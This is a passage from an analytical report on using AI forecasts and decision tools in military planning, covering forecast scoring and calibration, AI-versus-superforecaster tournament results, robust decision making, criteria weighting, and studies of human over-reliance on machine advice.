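Touchent's results show that agreement within one set of runs can mislead. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a launch rate of 93% in 30 English runs (95% confidence interval about 79% to 98%) and 17% in 30 Japanese runs (about 7% to 34%). A staff that had run only one version would have had good statistical grounds for confidence in its figure, and no sign that translation could reverse the result. Varying the model, wording and language would expose such differences. The staff should then report the results separately, because their average, 55%, is a rate that neither version produced.

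## The scored record of AI forecasts

A hundred simulated runs can give the same result and still be wrong about a real government, and the only way to find out is to compare the result with later events. Public forecasting tournaments compare predictions with events on a large scale. Organisers ask people and AI systems for the probability of a future event, such as a company filing for a share offering by mid-March, then score the answers once the outcome is known.

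### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

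If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how unpredictable the event is, which no forecaster can change. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. For an event with an 80% chance, an accurate forecaster averages 0.16, and one who says the event is certain to happen averages 0.20. That difference is small compared with the effect of luck on any single score, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

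To check calibration, an analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how many of the events in each group happened. The figures below are invented:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 50% | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

This forecaster is well calibrated up to 50% and overconfident above it. The 40 forecasts of 90% have an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Changing them all to 70% would improve the score to 0.21. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result across 40 forecasts. It would be more plausible with only ten, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave ten events a 90% chance would see seven or fewer of them happen about 7% of the time.

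A well-calibrated forecaster can still score worse than an overconfident one. Of the 200 events, 84 happened, so someone who answered 42% to every question would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any event from another. That person would score 0.244, which is worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.206.

### The standings in 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, issues rounds of 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. The best system came from Cassi AI, and systems from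 xAI and Google DeepMind were also level. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

The human sample in this comparison is old and fairly small. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and their score rests on the 57 market questions and 521 database questions that have since resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its own extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds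 that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons.

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives bots and people the same current questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, it scored 173 bots, most of them built by outside developers. It compared the ten best bots with a team of ten "Pros", its top human forecasters, on 99 shared questions. The events resolved between January and May, so the forecasts covered a few months at most. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the next season's scores. In the table, zero means the two teams did equally well and a negative score means the Pros did better.

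| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores from 2024 and 2025 are out of date because newer systems have replaced the ones tested. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

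AI had already passed the general public by October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had fallen from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd within a year. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such contests to exhibition matches. Together, the results put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters on short-range public questions.

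Some of that accuracy depends on information a military staff would not have. ForecastBench's market questions come with a recent market price, which combines many people's judgments. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench also ran its own basic models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

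A secret river crossing would have no prediction market, so AI systems would have to forecast its outcome without a market price. The leading systems search the news and combine several models, so they might lose less accuracy than the basic models do without a price, but no comparison of their accuracy with and without one exists. News searches would also find little about a secret plan, so the staff would have to supply the intelligence.

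### Forecasts about wars

ForecastBench includes its conflict questions in a general score, and Metaculus breaks down its spring results by type of answer, not by subject. Evidence on how well AI forecasts war therefore has to come from smaller studies.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether a conflict would escalate, meaning that deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and the conflict escalated in 132 of them. Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that were predicted. A perfect score is 1. A simple statistical model using 11 facts about recent violence scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. Predicting escalation every time also scored 0.33.

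The models' predictions mostly followed each country's reputation. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, such as Israel and Iran, although five of those cases did escalate.

The statistical model had an advantage in this comparison, because the language models received only a country's name and the dates. But when Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompts, both language models did worse overall, so a lack of data was not the whole problem. Current systems may handle such data better. In the test on the 2026 war with Iran, newer models with access to the news forecast economics and logistics better than political signals. If that pattern holds, a staff has more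 reason to trust a model's forecast of a fuel shortage than its forecast of an enemy's decision.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Every tournament question eventually gets an answer, but when a staff compares forecasts for two plans, only the plan the commander chooses will have an outcome to check its forecast against.

Suppose a program estimates 40 casualties for Plan A and 90 for Plan B. The commander chooses A and the force suffers 42 casualties, so the program's record looks excellent. If B would have led to only 15 casualties, the estimates led the commander to choose the worse plan, but the record doesn't show this. The error can also persist, because if the program overestimates casualties for every plan like B, commanders will keep rejecting those plans and never see the outcomes that could expose it.

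In a game, researchers can score forecasts of what would have happened under different conditions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities and fight. The researchers give a model a report on the game at turn 60 and ask it about later turns. They then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play the copy forward. Both versions have outcomes, so the researchers can score a forecast for each.

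Their early results suggest that predicting the effect of a change is harder than predicting an undisturbed game. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of about 0.17 on ordinary questions, and about the same when the wording was conditional but nothing in the game had changed. When the government in the game was actually changed, its score rose to 0.36, which is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50% and requires confident mistakes. This test was a pilot with one model, and Freeciv is far simpler than a war. Across 30 models, the correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's real database questions was 0.43, so success in one only partly predicts success in the other.

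Outside games, organisers can score a conditional question only when its condition comes true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement, and a year later they still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on these questions. Forecasts of a military plan's consequences are conditional on the plan being carried out, so the tournament standings probably overstate how well the same systems would make them.

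### Why past strikes can look cheap

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a commander. Suppose that leaders have faced 100 crises, half against weak enemies and half against strong ones. They usually strike when the enemy is weak and usually choose a blockade when it is strong. In this invented record, a blockade costs half as many casualties as a strike against either kind of enemy:

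| Enemy | Strikes | Average casualties per strike | Blockades | Average casualties per blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Strong | 5 | 200 | 45 | 100 |
| All | 50 | 38 | 50 | 91 |

If the next enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, a strike will result in an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 110 casualties, and a blockade 55. Strikes average less than half as many casualties as blockades in the bottom row because 45 of the 50 strikes hit weak enemies.

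A forecaster who says "if they strike, expect 38 casualties" may still score well, because leaders will go on striking mostly when the enemy is weak. The forecast answers a question about the crises in which strikes happen. The commander wants to know what a strike would cause in this crisis, which is

E(casualties if we choose a) = Σ_w P(w) × E(casualties | a, w),

where a is the action, w is the enemy's strength, and P(w) is the chance of that strength in the present crisis, whatever the commander decides. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a forecasting company's guide for customers, draws the same line. It recommends one tool for conditions in the outside world and another for choices the customer controls.

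The correction works only if the record includes whatever made the leaders decide to strike. They may have relied on secret intelligence or on a judgment of enemy morale that nobody wrote down. The example also contains only five strikes against strong enemies, so the estimate of 200 is unreliable. If leaders had never struck a strong enemy, the correction could not produce an estimate.

Astral Codex Ten describes a possible remedy in which an AI makes a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for software. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. With 100 past crises, most of the combinations would have no precedent, and the model would have to forecast them from general knowledge.

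### Checks that need no outcome

A staff can't score forecasts for a rejected plan, but it can check whether they contradict one another. For example, the chance of losing at least 50 people cannot exceed the chance of losing at least 20, and the chance that a bridge stands plus the chance that it does not must equal 100%.

Language models often break such rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. The study also asked the model about related events, including the opposite of each original event. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 20 percentage points more or less than 100%.

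The researchers then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on each group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. This cut the contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

A staff could also check whether a model's estimates for a plan are consistent with each other, even if it expects to reject the plan. Suppose that a model gives an 80% chance that a bridge stands, a 90% chance of success if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of success must then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If the model's direct estimate of that chance is 60%, at least one of the four figures is wrong, and the staff has a reason to go back to the evidence. A direct estimate of 78% would pass the check, but all four figures could still be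 wrong.

### What a staff could score

The plan that a commander does choose produces many outcomes within hours or days. A staff could record predictions about them before the operation begins:

| Subject | Example of a forecast | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 70% chance that the lead battalion reaches the river by 06:00 on day two | Position reports |
| Own losses | 10% chance of fewer than 5 casualties in 48 hours, 50% of fewer than 12, 90% of fewer than 30 | Medical and personnel records |
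| Munitions | 80% chance of firing fewer than 400 artillery rounds on day one | Supply records |
| Enemy moves | 40% chance that the enemy commits its reserve within 24 hours | Later intelligence |

Each forecast needs a deadline and a definition of the event, both fixed in advance. In the Iran test, Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event and counted it as a "no" if it had not happened by the time of writing, although it could still happen later. Forecasts of enemy moves would be the hardest to score, because the staff may never learn where the enemy's reserve was.

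A forecast of a quantity needs to give values at several probabilities, as in the row for losses. If such forecasts are well calibrated, casualties will reach or exceed the 90% figure in about one operation in ten. The published Gulf War forecasts were mostly single numbers or ranges with no stated probability, so nobody could check their calibration this way. Lee and colleagues report that in Freeciv, at horizons of 180 turns or more, a civilisation's treasury fell about half the time below a level that a model had given it only a 10% chance of falling below. A similar error about ammunition stocks would leave a force short in half of its operations when it had planned to be short in one in ten.

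Scores would also show how much weight to give the software's forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined the forecasts of four language models with existing ones from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet the combination improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%, because the models sometimes made different errors. The benefit from a model roughly halved when it saw the existing forecast first, so a staff should get the model's estimate before showing the model their own. The method needed at least 150 resolved questions before it began adjusting forecasts, and many headquarters would take a long time to collect that many.

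The outcomes predicted for one operation share causes, such as a storm that delays every column and raises fuel use everywhere. Many forecasts about one operation, like repeated runs of one model, therefore provide far fewer independent tests than there are forecasts. The staff would learn more from a few forecasts about each of many operations and exercises.

Commanders also change plans. If a commander calls off a river crossing after a bad first hour, a forecast of the whole day's losses can't be scored. Prediction markets refund bets when a condition fails, and a staff could likewise cancel the forecast. But commanders are most likely to call off the crossings that go badly, so the remaining scores would come mainly from crossings that went well, and the record would understate the losses from crossings. The staff could still score a forecast of the first hour's losses, because that hour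 was over before the commander called off the crossing.

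## Showing which assumptions and priorities decide the choice

A staff that starts scoring its forecasts now may need years to learn how far to trust them, and it has to choose between plans long before that. It can already find out which of its unproven figures the choice depends on. In the bridge example, the ranking changed at a 70% chance that the bridge was standing, so the estimate of 80% was worth rechecking, whereas an estimate of 99% would not have been. When a plan depends on dozens of uncertain figures, the staff needs a computer to do this.

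### Robust decision making and the munitions mix

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for this search. Analysts run each option through a model under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which each option fails, and look for one that does acceptably well under most of the combinations. They do not have to agree first on which future is most likely.

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of air-launched weapons the United States should stock. The Pentagon has to buy these weapons years before it knows which war it will fight. Loeb (2005) reported that when the Pentagon bought precision-guided weapons, it predicted demand from a few specific scenarios and did not make cost an integral factor, so planners could not readily see what they gained or lost by changing the mix.

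The analysts first stated the options, each of which combined a mix of weapons with a rule for restocking after a campaign. A program then generated many thousands of possible 20-year series of campaigns, and a fast model inside it assigned weapons to targets. Next, the analysts looked for the futures in which each option fell short. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) explains how an algorithm searches such failures for shared conditions, such as a second war soon after the first. Planners look at those conditions, revise the weak options and run the test again.

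One of the strategies performed well across a wide range of futures, and its success depended on the restocking rule as well as on the weapons. For example, suppose a force has 10,000 missiles, fires 7,000 in one war and fights again three years later. If it buys 1,000 a year, it starts the second war with 6,000. If it buys 2,000 a year after heavy use, it starts with 9,000. An analysis of only the first war would rate the two policies as equal.

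Lempert and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and they tested the strategies only in simulated wars.

### One best answer, or 196

An earlier RAND study shows more of the arithmetic. Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997), in *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, used a model that chose the numbers of three types of weapon that would finish an air campaign in the shortest time. With its best-estimate inputs, the model recommended 15,502 of Weapon 1, which seemed a lot to stake on one weapon. The researchers therefore lowered its assumed reliability and ran the model again:

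| Reliability of Weapon 1 | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 | Weapon 3 | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15,502 | 6,960 | 5,003 | 22 |
| 90% | 12,781 | 9,570 | 5,794 | 22 |
| 85% | 12,927 | 9,617 | 5,206 | 22 |
| 80% | 12,446 | 10,291 | 6,101 | 23 |

The finishing time barely changed, but the recommended quantity of Weapon 1 fell, rose and fell again. An analyst might conclude that the model was faulty, or that someone had to measure reliability to within a percentage point.

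Neither was true. When the researchers tested the mixes for 90%, 85% and 80% at the other two reliabilities, the time stayed the same to the nearest day. Many mixes were almost equally good, and the model had selected the one that was faster by a fraction of a day. A wider search at 100% reliability found 196 mixes that finished in 22 to 23 days, using from about 5,000 to more than 15,000 of Weapon 1. Some of these also worked at 90% and 85%, so a buyer could choose one of them without settling the argument about reliability.

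If a program that ranks plans shows a staff only the top one, the staff may think it needs that plan to act quickly. Seeing the other 195 would let it choose the cheapest plan, or the one likely to harm the fewest civilians, with a delay of at most a day.

### What someone would have to believe

Often no option does well everywhere, and the staff has to compare failures. Popper recommends measuring regret, the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the result of the best available plan for that future. Take three invented weapon mixes and a campaign in which the enemy may or may not jam satellite navigation:

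| Mix | Days without jamming | Days with jamming | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly satellite-guided | 22 | 40 | 12 |
| Balanced | 25 | 30 | 3 |
| Mostly other weapons | 31 | 28 | 9 |

The balanced mix is best in neither future, so a staff that looked only for the best mix in each would never pick it. But its largest regret is only three days. If p is the chance of jamming, the three averages are 22 + 18p, 25 + 5p and 31 − 3p, and the balanced mix has the lowest for any p between about 23% and 75%. Two intelligence officers who put the chance of jamming at 35% and 65% should therefore choose the same mix, and they don't need to resolve their disagreement first. The staff does need to resolve a disagreement with an officer who thinks jamming almost impossible, because that officer should choose a different mix.

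Popper proposes that analysts ask leaders what they would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. When nobody can predict what will happen, this is a better question than asking for a prediction. However, Popper acknowledges that no complete system of this kind exists in the US national security establishment, and his chart of four competing plans is adapted from a study of Israel's natural gas.

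Readers can also misread success rates and regret. Analysts usually spread the runs evenly across the possible assumptions, however likely each one is, so a plan that succeeds in 90% of the runs does not have a 90% chance of success. The runs in which it fails could represent the conditions most likely to occur. Regret compares a plan only with the other plans considered, so even if every plan would lose the battle, one of them still has zero regret.

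### Assumption-based planning

A staff without a suitable model can still look for the assumptions that matter. RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning to do this, and Popper suggests using it before any computer runs. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps. Suppose a plan brings all its supplies through an ally's port. The staff first lists the plan's assumptions, including that the port will stay open. It then picks out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable to some plausible event, such as a change of government. Third, it chooses signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is failing, such as port officials starting to delay military cargo. Fourth, it plans shaping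 actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as signing an access agreement now. Fifth, it plans hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption's failure, such as keeping some supplies on ships that can unload over a beach.

The method can handle an ally's politics, which a combat simulator probably leaves out. But Dewar does not try to measure a plan's effectiveness or chance of success, so the staff learns that the port matters but not how many casualties its closure would cause. Robust decision making can estimate that number if the model includes the port. Both methods fail if nobody thinks of the relevant assumption. A language model could propose more assumptions, although the MA-Bench results suggest that it would miss many.

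### Weights are value judgments

Knowing every consequence of each plan would not always settle the choice, because one plan may be faster and another safer for civilians. Staffs commonly handle such trade-offs by scoring each plan on several criteria, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

Suppose that Plan A scores 9 for speed and 4 for civilian safety, while Plan B scores 5 and 8. If speed has a weight of w and civilian safety has the rest, the totals are

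A = 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w and B = 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

| Weight on speed | Weight on civilian safety | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 6.0 | 6.8 | B |
| 49% | 51% | 6.45 | 6.53 | B |
| 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | Tie |
| 51% | 49% | 6.55 | 6.47 | A |
| 60% | 40% | 7.0 | 6.2 | A |

Any move away from equal weights decides which plan ranks first. No intelligence report can show that 51% is the correct weight, because the weight expresses how much the commander cares about time compared with civilian lives.

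The points make this hard to see. Suppose that each point of speed stands for two hours, and that civilian safety starts at 10 for no deaths and drops one point for every three. Plan A then saves eight hours but causes 12 more civilian deaths, 18 instead of 6. Equal weights treat this as an even trade, at 1.5 deaths for each hour saved. An officer who would readily approve "50–50" weights might refuse to approve the same trade stated in deaths and hours.

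The scale can also change which plan wins, even if the weights stay the same. If the staff makes each safety point equal to six deaths, Plan A scores 7 for its 18 deaths and Plan B scores 9 for its 6. At equal weights, Plan A now wins by 8 to 7, although the forecasts are the same. Reviewers therefore need to see the hours and deaths as well as the weights.

### Two systems for scoring unlike plans

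The problem gets worse when the plans have little in common. *Course of Action Simulation Analysis* (Hanna, Reaper and colleagues, 2005) describes an Air Force project that tried to compare options as different as a propaganda campaign and a major attack. The project used three levels of measures. The top level was the commander's requirements, such as the survival of friendly forces. The middle level was measurable tests, such as cutting a factory's output by 90%, and the bottom level was counts, such as missions flown and direct hits.

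A program called JavaRank displayed the plans as rows and the measures as columns. Users could change the weights, sort by any column and open a summary score to see the figures that made it up. Scores that met their goals appeared in bold, and those that missed appeared in italics. The colours, which ran from red to green, did not depend on those goals, so a cell could look fairly green even though the plan did not meet the commander's minimum.

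Hanna and colleagues found the display effective, though they report no trial that measured this. The air-defence simulator they used could not model indirect effects well, and they expected subject-matter experts to judge matters such as enemy morale, so a column of scores can mix simulation results with opinion. They also noticed that stated goals were often proxies. A commander might ask for control of the air when the real aim was safe supply lines, and a plan could score well on air control without making the supply lines safe. They concluded that the highest-scoring plan might not be the best, because when the staff is unsure what the enemy will do, a plan that does well against many enemy responses may be wiser than one that does best against the expected response.

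In the 2025 conference paper *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Ambtman try to represent the vagueness of experts' judgments. Experts compare criteria in pairs, using words. The program turns each phrase into a "fuzzy" number with a low, middle and high value, so "somewhat more important" might become 2, 3 and 4. It averages the experts' answers, derives weights for the criteria from them, and multiplies the weights by the plans' scores. It then converts each plan's total into one ordinary number.

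In the demonstration's hypothetical scenario, a terrorist group plans to kill a president with a drone carrying 3 kg of explosives. Three experts, in cyber operations, military operations and military law, compared three responses: cutting the capital's power so that the president's speech would be cancelled, tampering with the drone's controls so that it flew at random, and jamming its links. Tampering with the controls ranked first on the six criteria of simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality taken together.

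The fuzzy numbers represent the imprecision in what experts say, which is better than treating their answers as exact. But the final score has no range, so the commander doesn't see that imprecision. Averaging also hides disagreement. If one expert thinks proportionality is five times as important as surprise and another thinks the reverse, the two criteria end up with equal weights, just as they would if both experts had called them equal. Maathuis and Ambtman do not report whether different weights would have changed the winner.

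The choice of criteria is a bigger problem. None of the six measures a plan's chance of stopping the drone. Even if a staff had already screened out hopeless plans, the rest could differ greatly in that chance. Surprise and stealth overlap, so a plan that is hard to detect may earn credit twice. Proportionality is one of the six weighted criteria, so a plan could make up for a poor proportionality score with simplicity and surprise. The law does not allow that trade, so a staff should apply the legal test first and score only the plans that pass. The proportionality scores also come from a separate machine-learning model that the paper does not describe, so a reader can't check how it treated the danger of an armed drone flying at random over a capital city.

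### What a reviewer needs to see

Gompert, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Setting Global Defense Strategy in the Face of Uncertainty*, compare strategies by showing effectiveness, risks and resources at the same time. The same approach would suit a commander's choice between plans. For the fast plan and the safer plan above, a display that a reviewer could check might contain the following, with invented figures:

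| What the display needs | Entry for Plans A and B |
|---|---|
| Separate costs, each with an 80% range | A: 6 hours (5 to 9) and 18 civilian deaths (6 to 50). B: 14 hours (12 to 19) and 6 civilian deaths (2 to 17) |
| The difference between the plans | B takes 8 hours longer and avoids 12 deaths (4 to 33) |
| What would reverse a preference for B | Displaced families sheltering along B's road, or enemy reinforcements arriving within 12 hours |
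| Sources and dates | Phone counts from six days ago, road survey from yesterday |
| What nobody estimated | Deaths from loss of clean water, reaction of the neighbouring government |

The second row, which gives the range for the difference between the plans, is easy to leave out, but it can show that one plan is safer even when the ranges for civilian deaths overlap. Suppose most of the uncertainty comes from the number of people in the area. If there are more than expected, both plans cause more deaths, and Plan A still causes about three times as many as Plan B. A reader who saw only the overlapping ranges might conclude that either plan could be safer.

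US intelligence analysts already work under similar rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should say what follows if the assumption is wrong. The directive also gives probability ranges for words such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%).

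A consequence estimate could adopt most of this, with two additions. The verbal scale is too coarse when a choice depends on a particular value. If the better plan changes at a 70% chance that the bridge is standing, "likely" could mean a chance above or below that point, so the display should give both the estimate and the switching point as numbers. The directive also gives little guidance on weights, because intelligence analysts are supposed to leave policy choices to others, but a plan's reviewer has to see whose priorities produced the ranking.

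The details also have to reach the commander. Popper uses the organisation theorist Herbert Simon's term "uncertainty absorption" for the way they get lost. Junior staff know which sources are weak, but each summary on the way up drops some of that knowledge, so leaders receive a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports. Requiring a date and source beside each figure would slow this loss, and letting the commander open a figure to see the runs or reports behind it would recover some of the detail. The front page can stay short if it lists only the assumptions that would change the choice.

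### Time, and errors in the model itself

This kind of analysis can take too long for a staff in a hurry. Brooks and colleagues needed 1,150 model runs of 35 to 150 minutes each. The runs took four to five days on eight to 13 workstations, and the whole analysis took ten weeks of an analyst's time. That is reasonable for decisions about future weapons and forces, the field for which Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) highlighted robust decision making in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, but it is too slow for a brigade that has to move tonight.

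A small version is much quicker. Two plans and five assumptions that may each be true or false make 2 × 2⁵ = 64 runs. A program as fast as the Swedish one, which assessed about ten layouts a second, would finish them in under seven seconds. Choosing the five assumptions takes longer, but a staff can do that in advance for its standing plans and update the values in a crisis. An officer without a simulator can work out a switching point like the bridge's 70% on paper. Staffs with only a minute or two to decide would have to rely on limits worked out beforehand.

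A harder objection to answer is that varying the inputs leaves the model's own structure untested. Thousands of runs can vary every input and still use the same wrong equation. The input ranges can also be wrong. If analysts in 1990 had varied the quality of Coalition troops by 50% either way, every run would have missed the Gulf War's result, because the square law comes near that result only with a fortyfold advantage.

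Popper proposes treating cause and effect as uncertain too. Experts who disagree about how an enemy reacts can each write their reasoning as explicit rules, and analysts then run every plan under each set of rules. Brooks and colleagues similarly suggest choosing a solution that works in several models, so the staff don't have to argue about whose model is best. This helps only if the models differ in the rules that matter, such as how they calculate losses.

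Brooks and colleagues disclose a gap of this kind in their study. Every run assumed good weather and no aircraft losses. Under those conditions, all 196 mixes finish the campaign in 22 to 23 days, but some may depend on weapons that cannot find a target through cloud, or on aircraft that would have been shot down in the first week. More runs of the same model would not show which mixes these are. A display of the results should list weather and aircraft losses in the row for what nobody estimated.

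## Whether human reviewers catch errors in machine advice

Listing the weak assumptions behind a plan helps only if the reader acts on the list. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Counting how often people agree with a machine doesn't measure either one. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, an officer who accepts all of them is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 errors.

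### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how much about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, relied on military advice. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

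After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. It came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. They changed it about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and slightly more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. After AI advice, people who had failed every practice round changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

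Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. They attribute the peak to people who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to know its limits. The estimate for the top is less certain because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

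Changing an answer can be the right choice, because the advice may be right. The average practice score was also only 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. Horowitz and Kahn's results on whether the changes improved answers are therefore more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the least AI background improved their answers in about half of their changes, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

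### Cadets, soldiers and specialists

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

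Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets had got 77% of answers right in practice, against 52% for civilians, but the adjusted estimates suggest that this does not explain the whole gap. Military training might explain the rest, although the study cannot separate its effect from that of West Point's admissions process.

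Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This seems too high, because if half of the advice was right, participants must have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so the figure is weak evidence of distrust.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a larger experiment that used serving personnel and a more realistic tool, a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the system,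 especially if many civilians might be harmed. The experiment measured approvals rather than errors, so it shows which source participants trusted more but not whether they could spot a bad target.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often pathology experts followed wrong AI advice. The experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistaken one after right advice 29 times. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

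### From volunteers to staff officers

Training seems to help reviewers catch errors in machine advice, but they still miss many. In *AI Knows Best* (2025), trained tutors and online volunteers judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the volunteers 75.5%. Both groups would have made some of those mistakes without the labels, but participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer.

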